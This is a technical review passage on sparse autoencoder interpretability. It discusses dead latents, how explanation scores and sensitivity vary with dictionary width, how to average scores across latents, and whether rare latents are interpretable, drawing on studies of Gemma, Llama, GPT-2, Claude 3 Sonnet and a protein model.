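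The experiment shows that many of these latents can fire, but it is weaker evidence that their descriptions are correct. A latent that fires on one isolated token may not respond to the described concept in ordinary text. The experiment also had no control prompts built from unrelated tokens, so some latents may have fired simply because the prompts were unusual. A stricter test would require the latent to fire more often on natural sentences that fit its description than on similar sentences that don't. It would also ignore activations on the opening marker, as Paulo and colleagues did because the Gemma SAEs weren't trained on it.

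### Three kinds of dead latent

A count of dead latents combines three situations:

- **Missing trigger.** The latent works, but the sample contains nothing that activates it. This is probably true of most dead latents in Paulo and colleagues' Gemma dictionary, where changing the text collection cut the silent share from 15% to 1%.
- **Broken encoder.** The decoder direction is meaningful, but the encoder can no longer make the latent fire. For example, a latent may learn a useful direction and then stop firing as other weights change. Simon and colleagues found that training pushed some active latents permanently below zero in this way.
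- **Near its random initial state.** The latent has learned little or nothing since training began.

The first thing to check is the latent's pre-activation, the value the encoder computes before ReLU, TopK or a threshold sets small values to zero. If the pre-activation rises above the cutoff on new text that fits the description, the original sample lacked text that triggers the latent. If it stays below the cutoff, either the encoder fails to detect the feature or the description is wrong.

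Adding the latent's own decoder direction to ordinary activations tests the encoder without relying on the description. If $w_i$ is the encoder direction, adding $a$ units of $v_i$ changes the pre-activation by $a\,(w_i \cdot v_i)$. If that product is positive, the amount needed to reach a cutoff $\theta_i$ is

$$a = \frac{\theta_i - z_i^{\mathrm{pre}}}{w_i \cdot v_i}.$$

Suppose the pre-activation is $-2$, the cutoff is 0 and $w_i \cdot v_i$ is 0.8. Adding the direction makes the latent fire once $a$ passes 2.5, which is realistic if other latents often have activations of 5 or more. If the pre-activation is $-200$, $a$ must pass 250, and natural text is unlikely to produce a value that large. If $w_i \cdot v_i$ is zero or negative, adding the direction can never make the latent fire. In a TopK SAE, the cutoff is the lowest value in the top $k$, which varies by token, so the test needs many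 tokens.

A latent near its initial state can pass this test if the SAE used tied initialisation, because its encoder and decoder directions still match. The best way to identify such a latent is to compare its weights with a saved copy from the start of training. Without a saved copy, researchers can check how similar its encoder and decoder directions are. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) used tied initialisation and found that the dead latents were almost exactly those whose encoder and decoder had stayed closely aligned. Nearly all of these latents had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with every latent in another SAE, and Dooms and Wilhelm judged that they were probably not valid features.

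That is about what chance would produce, since the closest match between a random direction and 12,288 others in GPT-2's 768 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. Neither high encoder–decoder alignment nor the lack of a match in a second SAE is conclusive alone. Liu and Deng found an average encoder–decoder similarity of about 0.8 in the Gemma 2 9B SAEs, so high alignment is also normal for working latents. The second SAE might also lack a latent for a real but very rare concept. The evidence that a latent is random is strongest when its weights have barely changed during training, it has no close match in another SAE, and steering with it has no describable effect.

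### Why a fluent description is not evidence of use

VocabProj always produces a list of top tokens, even for a random direction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then asked GPT-4o mini for "a cohesive theme" and told it to disregard noise, without giving it the option of answering that there is no theme. A plausible description may therefore come from a few related tokens in an otherwise random list.

SAEVerbalizer also produces fluent descriptions of directions that aren't latents. When Meng and colleagues reversed the direction of a latent for "lessons learned", the verbalizer produced "lesson plan". When they added the directions for exhaustion and deadlines, it produced "deadlines and exhaustion". These outputs suggest the verbalizer responds to meaning in the activation space, but they don't show that the model uses either direction as a separate feature.

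Steering is similarly limited because it shows how the model responds when researchers insert a direction, but not whether the model ever produces that direction itself. Good results on practical tasks don't settle the question either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports one comparison in which the best SAE with frozen or partly frozen random weights scored only 1.9% below a fully trained one at classifying text with a single latent, and 2.7% below it at editing the model's behaviour.

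Removing an active latent and measuring the change in output gives better evidence that the model uses it, but a dead latent's activation is already zero, so removing it changes nothing. Researchers can instead collect natural text about the described concept and measure how strongly the model's activations point along the latent's decoder direction. If this component is larger than on similar text about other things, they can remove it and test whether the model gets worse at handling the concept. Performance should drop more than when they remove an equally large component in a random direction. A larger drop would be evidence that the model uses the direction, but not that the SAE's encoder can detect it.

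## Comparing explanation scores across dictionary widths

As a dictionary gets wider, its average latent activates less often and usually on a narrower range of text. In most published comparisons, average explanation scores still rise slightly with width, up to a few hundred thousand latents. Sensitivity falls, however, so latents in wider dictionaries more often fail to activate on text that resembles their known examples. Nearly all of this evidence comes from latents that activate often enough to test, in dictionaries much narrower than the largest ones.

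### Detection and fuzzing scores

Paulo and colleagues ran their pipeline on SAEs of different widths and on individual neurons. These are the median scores:

| Source of the latents | Fuzzing | Detection | Middle half of detection scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised TopK SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.53–0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16k latents | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.59–0.79 |
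| Gemma 2 9B, 131k latents | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262k latents | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68–0.85 |

The two Gemma dictionaries give the fairest comparison, because the language model, explainer and scorer are the same. An eightfold increase in width raised the median detection score by 0.04, which is small compared with the spread between latents. If each median comes from about 500 latents, the size of the main test set, the gain is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Sparsity differs little between the two widths, with L0 averaging 39 across the model's 42 layers for the 16k residual-stream dictionaries and 43 for the 131k ones. The average latent therefore fires about once in 420 tokens in the narrower dictionaries and once in 3,000 in the wider ones.

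The Llama result is weaker evidence about width because the model and the training text also changed. Paulo and colleagues trained the Llama SAEs on RedPajama-v2, the collection they later searched for activating passages, whereas the Gemma SAEs were trained on other data. The width is also uncertain, since an appendix lists the Llama dictionaries as having 65k latents.

The scores cover only latents with enough activating passages, and a wider dictionary has more latents that fall short. As an approximation, suppose the test excludes every latent with 200 firings or fewer. These make up about 30% of the 131k dictionary and 10% of the 16k one. If all the excluded latents scored near chance, the median over all latents would be about 0.65 for the wider dictionary and 0.68 for the narrower one. If they all scored near the top, the medians would be about 0.83 and 0.72. Including the excluded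 latents could therefore reverse the wider dictionary's gain or nearly triple it.

When the passages came from the Pile instead of RedPajama-v2, half as many latents in the 131k dictionary fired fewer than 200 times, and the median detection score was slightly higher, at 0.76. This makes the worst case less likely, although the change of text may itself have raised scores.

A cleaner comparison would change only the width. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs that would allow this, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but they scored only the narrower ones. They drew 128 random latents from each of six dictionaries, covering three layers and two SAE designs. For each latent, GPT-4o read the 20 passages with the strongest activations, wrote a description and rated the pattern from 1 (not comprehensible) to 5 (clear and consistent).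 The two designs did equally well, and a manual check found about 10% of latents uninterpretable.

For the wider dictionaries, He and colleagues reported lower firing frequencies and gave examples of new latents. One fired only on Brexit, whereas the closest latent in the narrower dictionary covered historical movements in general. They counted a latent as inactive if it didn't fire in 100,000 tokens, so their inactive share includes rare latents as well as dead ones. They aimed to keep this share around 10%.

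### Token patterns on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues varied the width and L0 (the number of latents active per token) of SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and explained the latents with Neuron to Graph, which produces token patterns instead of sentences. Precision and recall generally improved as width increased and L0 decreased. Dead latents probably had little effect on these results, since the auxiliary loss left almost none by the end of training.

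One dictionary, with only 2,048 latents and 512 active on each token, broke the trend. Its latents were easy to explain on average because the average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. A pattern that matches every token would have perfect recall and 25% precision. For a dictionary with 131,072 latents and 32 active per token, the same pattern would have 0.02% precision. So wider and sparser dictionaries did better even though their latents were harder to predict by guessing.

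This result applies only to token-pattern explanations, which fit a latent well if it responds to a fixed phrase. Feature splitting tends to produce such latents, so the improvement might mean that latents became more phrase-like rather than easier to explain in general. Gao and colleagues computed explanation scores for 400 random latents per dictionary and found it hard to see any trend, beyond some sign of which dictionaries had very common latents.

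They also tested how much of the model's behaviour the explanations capture. They replaced each latent's activation with the value its token pattern predicted, decoded the result and inserted it into GPT-2. The model predicted text better when the explanations came from wider and sparser dictionaries. This test penalises false positives as well as misses, and it gives common latents more weight because their errors affect more tokens. A latent that never fires adds no error, so the result doesn't depend on how researchers count dead latents.

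SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, also found that wider SAEs have more interpretable latents, according to Tian and colleagues. The SAEBench dictionaries they used have about 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

### Sensitivity falls as width grows

Tian and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction when they measured how reliably latents fire. They tested 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 65k to 1M and L0 from 20 to 200. For each latent, they gave a text generator 15 examples, consisting of the latent's ten strongest activations and five others sampled with more weight on strong ones. The latent's score was the share of ten generated texts on which it fired.

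Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in the 65k dictionaries and 0.85 to 0.87 in the 1M ones. Latents in the 1M dictionaries therefore failed to fire on about 14% of similar texts, roughly double the 7% in the 65k dictionaries. At a fixed width, dictionaries with more active latents per token had higher sensitivity.

These averages cover a small part of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues started with 2,500 latents per dictionary, then applied the minimum of 15 examples and the test on shortened examples. In the 1M dictionaries, an average of 2,278 latents reached the second filter, which suggests that the first removed fewer than a tenth. An average of 485 passed the second, compared with 1,144 in each 65k dictionary.

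Fewer latents survive the filter in wider dictionaries, either because they more often need context beyond the ten tokens on either side of an activation or because they fire less dependably when the context changes. In the second case, the filter would remove unreliable latents and make the fall in sensitivity look smaller than it is. Sensitivity still fell as width increased at every filter threshold that Tian and colleagues tried.

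They also checked whether wider dictionaries did worse only because their latents fire less often. They weighted the latents so that every dictionary had the same mix of firing frequencies, then recomputed average sensitivity. It still fell with width, which rules out frequency differences as the main cause among the latents tested, but not among latents too rare to pass the first filter.

The decline could instead come from generated texts that don't match the examples. To test this, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare texts with a latent's activating examples, without telling them where each text came from. All the latents in this check had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. People rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Only one of the 62 generated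 texts seemed unrelated.

People may still overlook a distinction that affects when a latent activates. A latent that seems to cover recipes might respond only to recipes that list quantities in grams. It would then look unreliable on other recipes even though it was working correctly. Templeton and colleagues similarly cautioned in their study of Claude 3 Sonnet that many latents may represent something more specific than their visualisations show. Wider dictionaries contain more narrow latents, so some of the measured decline could come from distinctions that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the human raters noticed.

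The trend also appears outside Gemma Scope. Tian and colleagues tested SAEBench dictionaries of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 1,000 latents from each. At an L0 of about 80, wider dictionaries had lower sensitivity for every design, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce scaling problems such as feature absorption.

### How both trends can hold

Explanation scores depend on how many activating passages fit the explanation, whereas sensitivity depends on how many fitting passages activate the latent. If $F$ means that the latent fires on a passage and $C$ that the passage fits the latent's pattern, the two quantities are related by

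$$P(F \mid C) = P(C \mid F)\,\frac{P(F)}{P(C)}.$$

The left side is sensitivity, and $P(C \mid F)$ corresponds to recall in a detection test. If every activating passage fits the pattern, recall is perfect, and sensitivity equals the latent's frequency divided by the pattern's frequency.

Suppose one passage in 1,000 is about algebra, and a latent fires on half of those passages and nothing else. The explanation "algebra" has perfect recall. It wrongly predicts activation on the other half of the algebra passages, but these make up only 0.05% of non-activating text. On a balanced test with random non-activating passages, the expected detection score is therefore 0.99975, even though the latent's sensitivity is 50%.

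Detection could therefore reveal the problem only if the non-activating passages included enough algebra. Near-miss passages from similar latents might include some, but when a latent fails to fire, another doesn't always fire in its place.

Feature splitting and absorption can move the average explanation score and latent sensitivity in opposite directions. A narrow dictionary might have one latent that fires on mathematics, accounting and some physics, which is hard to summarise. A wider one might have separate latents for algebra, geometry and tax returns. Each is easier to explain, so the average explanation score rises. But if still narrower latents absorb part of algebra, the algebra latent's sensitivity falls.

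The effect of L0 fits this account. Reducing L0, the number of latents active per token, improved Neuron to Graph explanations in Gao and colleagues' experiments but lowered sensitivity in Tian and colleagues'. Widening a dictionary and reducing L0 both make the average latent fire on less text, and each moved the two measures in opposite directions.

The token-pattern results are harder to reconcile with falling sensitivity, because a pattern's precision is also the probability that the latent fires when the pattern appears. The results likely differ because the patterns stay close to the original wording. Neuron to Graph keeps the tokens that a latent needs to fire, whereas GPT-4.1-mini writes new text with the same general traits. A latent could fire reliably on "don't stop" but not on "never stop". The two studies also used different language models and SAE designs, which may contribute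 to the difference.

In one 1M dictionary, Tian and colleagues found a positive rank correlation of 0.24 between interpretability and sensitivity, so the trends across widths don't mean that clearly explained latents are less sensitive. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, only 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, 23 had 0.2 or less, and eight had zero. Three of those eight may have scored zero because the generated texts began with the activating words, with no earlier context.

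### How to average the scores

Most studies give each tested latent equal weight. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that this can be misleading and recommended also weighting latents by how often they fire. If $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$ and $p_i$ its density, the two averages over a dictionary of width $n$ are

$$\bar{s}_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i s_i.$$

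The frequency-weighted average is the expected score of a latent when an activation is picked at random, so it describes the latents that someone would see on ordinary text. Dead latents have a weight of zero.

Smith and colleagues illustrated the difference with an extreme hypothetical dictionary. Most of its latents each detect one particular pair of adjacent tokens, while a few uninterpretable latents fire constantly and do the rest of the reconstruction. This dictionary gets an excellent score when all latents are weighted equally, but a poor one when they are weighted by how often they fire.

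The choice of weighting also mattered in real dictionaries. Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131k latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using several designs and values of L0. They scored each explanation by how well a language model's estimates of activation strength matched the true ranking. Equal-weight averages of these scores showed no clear pattern, but frequency-weighted averages fell as L0 rose in nearly all the SAEs. The exception was a modified JumpReLU design that penalises very common latents more heavily. Its frequency-weighted scores rose again at high L0, and they had no good explanation for this. All these dictionaries had the same width, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of width.

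The choice of weighting affects comparisons across widths because latents can split in wider dictionaries. Suppose a latent splits into ten, each with the same score as the original and a tenth of its density. The frequency-weighted average stays the same, but the equal-weight average moves towards that score, which now counts ten times. A wider dictionary can therefore raise its equal-weight average just by splitting latents that already had good explanations. Smith and colleagues warned of the reverse case, in which their penalty might break one uninterpretable common latent into several uninterpretable rarer ones.

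The invented example below shows how much the rules can differ. Both dictionaries have an L0 of 50, but the narrow one has 100,000 latents and the wide one has a million. The scores are detection scores. For latents too rare to test, the score is what they would get if someone found enough passages to test them.

| Group | Narrow: latents | Narrow: active per token | Narrow: score | Wide: latents | Wide: active per token | Wide: score |
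|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1,000 | 20 | 0.60 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary | 94,000 | 30 | 0.76 | 499,000 | 29.9 | 0.80 |
| Too rare to test | 3,000 | under 0.01 | 0.65 | 200,000 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Dead | 2,000 | 0 | – | 300,000 | 0 | – |

A rule that counts a latent as a failure gives it 0.50, the score for guessing.

| Rule | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Tested latents only, equal weight | 0.758 | 0.800 |
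| All alive latents, equal weight | 0.755 | 0.757 |
| All latents, equal weight, dead ones as failures | 0.750 | 0.680 |
| All latents, equal weight, dead and untested ones as failures | 0.745 | 0.650 |
| Weighted by firing frequency | 0.696 | 0.720 |

The first rule, which is closest to common practice, puts the wide dictionary clearly ahead. Including rare latents nearly removes its lead, and counting dead latents as failures puts it well behind. Weighting by frequency puts it ahead again but lowers both dictionaries' scores, because 1,000 very common latents with poor explanations account for 40% of all activations.

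Counting dead latents as failures makes sense for judging how efficiently a training method uses its latents, but it can also decide a comparison before any explanation is scored. Templeton and colleagues' 34M dictionary has 65% dead latents. If each dead latent scores 0.5, that dictionary could average at most 0.675, even if every alive latent scored 1. Their 1M dictionary, with 2% dead, would beat that if its alive latents averaged at least 0.68.

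A dictionary with a lower average score can still provide more information. The wide dictionary in the example has more than five times as many ordinary latents as the narrow one, and their explanations are better on average. Someone searching for a particular concept would be more likely to find it there.

Frequency weighting works well for understanding latent activity on typical text but is nearly useless for judging very rare latents. In the wide dictionary, raising the average score of the latents too rare to test from 0.50 to 1 would increase the frequency-weighted average by only 0.001.

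### The gap between scored and largest dictionaries

The "millions" in the title of Paulo and colleagues' paper refers to the total across many dictionaries, none of which has more than about 262,000 latents. For example, one dictionary of about 131,000 latents for each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers adds up to 5.5 million. The table compares some of the dictionaries in these studies with the largest ones.

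| Dictionary | Width | Mean density | Random sample with explanation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (He and colleagues) | 32,768 | one in 655 | yes |
| Gemma 2 9B (Paulo and colleagues) | 131,072 | about one in 3,000 | yes |
| Gemma 2 2B (Tian and colleagues) | 1,048,576 | one in 9,800 | yes, after excluding 79% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1M | 1,048,576 | below one in 3,500 | probably, 100 latents |
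| GPT-4, 16M | 16 million | – | no |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34M | 33,554,432 | below one in 110,000 | probably not |

The most informative sample at a million latents comes from Tian and colleagues, who drew 10,000 random latents from one Gemma Scope dictionary. Of these, 2,061 passed both filters, and 65% of those that passed had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. The share of the whole sample reaching 0.9 would be 13% if none of the excluded latents did, and 93% if all of them did. Many of the excluded latents may have clear meanings that depend on longer passages, so failing the filters isn't evidence that a latent is uninterpretable.

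Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each and used it to predict activations on new text. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average. Templeton and colleagues don't name the dictionary when they describe this comparison, but the experiment just before it used the 1M dictionary, so the latents probably came from that one. Only 2% of the latents in the 1M dictionary were dead, so the result is weak evidence about the 34M dictionary, where most latents were dead.

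Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well text matched the explanations of four latents, two of them from the 34M dictionary, using about 1,000 activations per latent. The text consistently matched when activations were strong, but the researchers had chosen these latents for their straightforward meanings. In another test, they prompted the model with the names of particular concepts, generated explanations for the five most active latents, and had a person judge whether any explanation specifically mentioned the concept. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, though even the 34M one had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs. The second test is good evidence that width adds useful latents, but it can't show what share of the dictionary is interpretable, because it started from concepts people could already name.

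Gao and colleagues likewise tested their GPT-4 dictionaries without running the explanation sweep on them. For each of 61 text-classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or identifying a language, they found the single latent that best predicted the answer. This measure improved during training for dictionaries with 128k, 1M and 16M latents. It uses only the best latent for each task, so it doesn't show how good a typical latent is. When they inspected latents themselves, most GPT-2 latents seemed interpretable even on random activations, but they judged that many random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning. They hoped that better methods, more latents and longer training would fix this. They also lacked the computing power to train the 16M dictionary to convergence, so even a full set of explanation scores for it would mix the effect of width with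 that of incomplete training.

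## Whether rare latents are easier or harder to interpret

Some researchers have found that almost none of the rarest latents in a dictionary are interpretable, while others have found rare latents with very clear meanings. Both findings can be correct because they concern different latents. Some are rare because training has nearly stopped them from activating, and others because they respond to something that seldom appears in text. None of the studies below compared rare and common latents from one dictionary using equal numbers of examples and equally hard tests.

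### The ultralow-density cluster

The best-known evidence that rare latents are hard to interpret comes from a very small model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained ReLU SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Their main dictionary had 4,096 latents. Over 100 million tokens, 168 (4%) never fired, and another 292 (7%) fired less than once per million tokens.

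In many of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, a plot of latent densities on a logarithmic scale had two peaks. In one example, the peaks were at about one in 10 million and one in 100,000. Almost all the latents in the denser group were interpretable, and almost none in the sparser group were. Bricken and colleagues called this observation anecdotal. They excluded the 292 very rare latents from their later analyses, so they published no interpretability scores for those latents.

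The denser group peaked at the density that marks the cutoff for "rare" here, so it also contained many rare latents. Low density alone therefore didn't make a latent uninterpretable. When the two groups overlapped in density, Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by also looking at each latent's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions. They concluded that the sparser group was probably an artifact of SAE training, not a property of the transformer.

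Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and summarised the results in a comment published with the paper. About 60% of the latents in Nanda's dictionary fired on fewer than one in 10,000 tokens, and none were completely dead. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction (97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average), and 95% of them fired at once on one input. But their decoder directions varied widely.

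Nanda couldn't work out what the shared encoder direction meant. A dictionary trained from a different random seed had a cluster with nearly the same direction, so the direction depends partly on the model. When Nanda kept the encoder perpendicular to that direction, a new cluster formed around another one. The rare latents contributed little to reconstruction.

A thousand uninterpretable latents with nearly the same encoder direction are closer to one latent repeated a thousand times than to a thousand separate concepts that are hard to explain. An average that weights every latent equally would count that one failure a thousand times.

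### Latents on their way to dying

A reader of Nanda's write-up suggested that these latents were dying but hadn't finished. Suppose a latent does nothing useful for reconstruction. Each time it fires, the L1 penalty raises the loss, so training adjusts its encoder to make it fire less. For an encoder direction $w$ of fixed length and an offset $b$, the best direction for this purpose is roughly

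$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)\right].$$

Nearly all the data lie on one side of the boundary that this direction defines. Useless latents would all move towards this direction, whatever they responded to at first. That would explain why they share an encoder direction and why the few inputs that still activate them have no obvious theme. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so the process would slow as the latent became rarer, and the latent could stay very rare for a long time without dying.

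Some of Bricken and colleagues' results fit this account. Longer training killed more of the ultralow-density latents. The dot product of encoder and decoder directions was close to 1 for ordinary latents but varied widely around 0 for the ultralow-density ones, as one would expect if those latents weren't detecting what they write into the reconstruction.

Nanda observed that dying latents began to fire more often after about 1.6 billion training tokens, whereas the reader expected them to become steadily rarer. By 2 billion tokens, most fired between once every 30,000 tokens and once every 10,000. Nanda had also been resetting the rarest latents every 120 million tokens, so the run doesn't show how they would have changed without resets. The reader proposed exempting a random subset from the resets and tracking their densities, which would test the expectation directly.

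If the L1 penalty creates the cluster, dictionaries trained without that penalty shouldn't have one. Gao and colleagues found only one peak in the densities of their TopK dictionaries, which have no L1 penalty. This supports the account but doesn't isolate the cause, because their training also used AuxK to revive silent latents. Gao and colleagues didn't report interpretability by density, so their rarest latents could still be harder to interpret than the rest. But Bricken and colleagues' finding may not apply to these dictionaries, because they have no separate cluster.

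### Rare latents under paraphrase

Evidence from newer dictionaries concerns how reliably latents fire. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tested whether latents that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase written by GPT-4o. These are the average rates for dictionaries trained on 10 million tokens:

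| Width | Active latents ($k$) | Rare | Medium | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 16 | 0.795 | 0.519 | 0.993 |
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.650 | 0.683 | 0.998 |
| 12,288 | 128 | 0.585 | 0.617 | 0.956 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that scaling selectively reduces the sensitivity of rare latents. But the latents they call rare are active on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors, at least 500 times as often as a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens. The mean density in both of the larger dictionaries is about 1%, so a latent of average density counts as rare. About 8,800 of the 11,900 alive latents in the widest dictionary are active on less than 0.5% of activation vectors, and Huang and colleagues left them out of the averages.

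Sensitivity also declined for medium latents, falling by about 0.07 for both rare and medium latents between the two larger dictionaries. In the smallest dictionary, which Huang and colleagues trained only once, rare latents were far more reliable than medium ones. They were also more reliable in three of the four dictionaries trained on fewer tokens. Only the latents active on at least half of all vectors were consistently reliable, and the widest dictionary had just 24 of them.

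Unlike Tian and colleagues, Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity by averaging GPT-2's activation vectors over all the tokens in a text and running the SAE on that average. They had trained the SAE to reconstruct vectors from individual tokens, so it may behave differently on averages. A latent that fires strongly on one word can also stop firing when that word's vector is averaged with dozens of others. If a latent responds to a specific word, not firing on a paraphrase without that word may be correct behaviour.

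Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$ to separate the effects of width and $k$. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while the averages for the three widths differed by only 0.019. On Gemma 2 9B, quadrupling the width at a fixed $k$ lowered their sensitivity only slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647.

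Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found that sensitivity rose with $L_0$. The different measures or the frequency bands may explain the disagreement. Quadrupling $k$ at a fixed width makes the average latent fire four times as often. Latents in the band from 0.5% to 5% are then rarer relative to the rest of their dictionary, so the comparison across values of $k$ is between different kinds of latents.

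Huang and colleagues traced the failures to the TopK cutoff. After paraphrasing, 94% of the active latents with scores closest to the cutoff were no longer active, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. A small change in wording can reorder latents with similar scores, even if the meaning stays the same.

They then added a training loss that helps a latent active on the original text stay ranked above its nearest competitors on the paraphrase. On 856 new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely affected reconstruction. Some of the unreliability therefore comes from how the SAE was trained and isn't inevitable for rare latents. The loss didn't help on Gemma. Sensitivity also depended heavily on the choice of texts. The same dictionaries, trained without the loss, scored 0.585 on the first set of texts and 0.467 on the second, a bigger gap than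 the one between the dictionaries with 3,072 and 12,288 latents.

### Latents for rare names and places

The best evidence that rare latents can be easy to interpret comes from the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Anthropic's researchers chose 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data, then checked which concepts had their own latent.

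Common concepts usually had one and rare concepts usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent was slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}},$$

where $N_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of alive latents. That is about one mention in a million tokens for the 1M dictionary and one in 12 million for the 34M one. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. Wider dictionaries therefore add latents for rarer names, and the meanings of such latents are easy to state.

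However, a concept's frequency can differ from its latent's density. The mean density of alive latents is $L_0/N_{\text{alive}}$, which is $L_0$ times the threshold. With an $L_0$ of up to 300, the average alive latent could fire up to 300 times as often as a concept at the threshold is mentioned. A latent for a small city might fire on every token of its name, on descriptions that don't name it, and weakly on other places nearby. Many latents for rare names may therefore fire much more often than the names appear. The experiment also started from concepts with known names, so it doesn't measure how many other rare latents lack a clear meaning.

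Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theoretical reason for this pattern. They assume that a model builds each representation $f(x)$ from a small number of basic features:

$$f(x) = A z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are the features' directions and only a few entries of $z(x)$ are above zero. Under further conditions, including a suitable choice of sparsity, they prove that dictionaries of increasing size approximately recover the most common features first and then progressively rarer ones.

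In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. If the theory is right, the latents that a wider dictionary adds are rare because they represent the next most common features. However, these tests didn't compare how interpretable common and rare latents are. The SAEs also took in one vector per text, so a feature's frequency is the share of texts it appears in, not the share of tokens.

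### Protein latents in the lower-frequency band

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* found clear latents at lower firing frequencies in a model that predicts protein structures. Each amino acid in an input chain (a residue) takes the place of a token. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the intruder test for 141 latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency and found the intruder at least half the time for 17 of them (12%).

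The researchers reported that almost no high-frequency latent had a clear interpretation, but they gave no count. The dictionary has only 2,048 latents, with 256 active on each residue, so the average latent fires on one residue in eight. Even a latent in the lower frequency band may fire thousands of times as often as a rare latent in a wide language-model dictionary.

Five of the 141 latents were rarely strongly active, reaching 60% of their maximum activation on fewer than 20 of the 196,175 residues studied. Two of those five passed the test, compared with 15 of the other 136. A difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the rarest latents by this measure did better.

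Some of the clear latents were very specific. One fired on a histidine in the His-Arg-Asp motif, a short sequence important to the function of enzymes called kinases. It fired on nine of the 23 such motifs in the data and on no other residue in proteins containing the motif. Three others responded to amino acids that bind zinc. The researchers checked these descriptions against existing protein annotations, which is better evidence than a plausible description alone.

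However, most of the passing latents responded mainly to one type of amino acid, which made the intruder test easier. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids found the intruder in 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for Claude. Under the same rule, 16 of the 17 latents would have passed. The result therefore reflects how consistently these latents fire on certain amino acids more than whether Claude could recognise their biological roles.

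### Very dense latents

Latents that fire very often, by contrast, can be clear when they fire strongly and confusing when they fire weakly. Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries. The two densest, active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, tracked how late or early a token came in the text. A third, active on about 30%, fired most strongly on the first token, but its weaker activations elsewhere seemed meaningless.

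Another recurring latent fired on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest activations were on repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves, but a random sample of its activations showed no clear pattern. Testing only its strongest activations would therefore make this latent look much more interpretable than it usually is.

Some dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, and the less dense latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspected that it cancelled unwanted activations of the other, because training had failed to find a better solution. When they let 512 latents fire on each token, the dictionaries had many dense latents and seemed noticeably less interpretable.

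Common latents are therefore a poor baseline for judging how interpretable rare latents are. If rare latents score better, it may be because very dense latents are unusually hard to explain. A comparison should separate latents that fire on 20% of tokens from those that fire on one token in 1,000, since most definitions count both as common.

### What each study means by "rare"

The frequencies in these studies differ by a factor of more than a million:

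| Source | What it describes | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Ultralow-density latents | Below one in a million tokens |
| Nanda's replication | Ultralow-frequency latents | Below one in 10,000 tokens |
| Huang and colleagues | Rare latents | One in 200 to one in 20 vectors |
| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | Low-frequency latents | 20th to 60th percentile; dictionary mean one in 8 residues |
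| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34M | Concepts with a 50% chance of a latent | About one mention in 12 million tokens |

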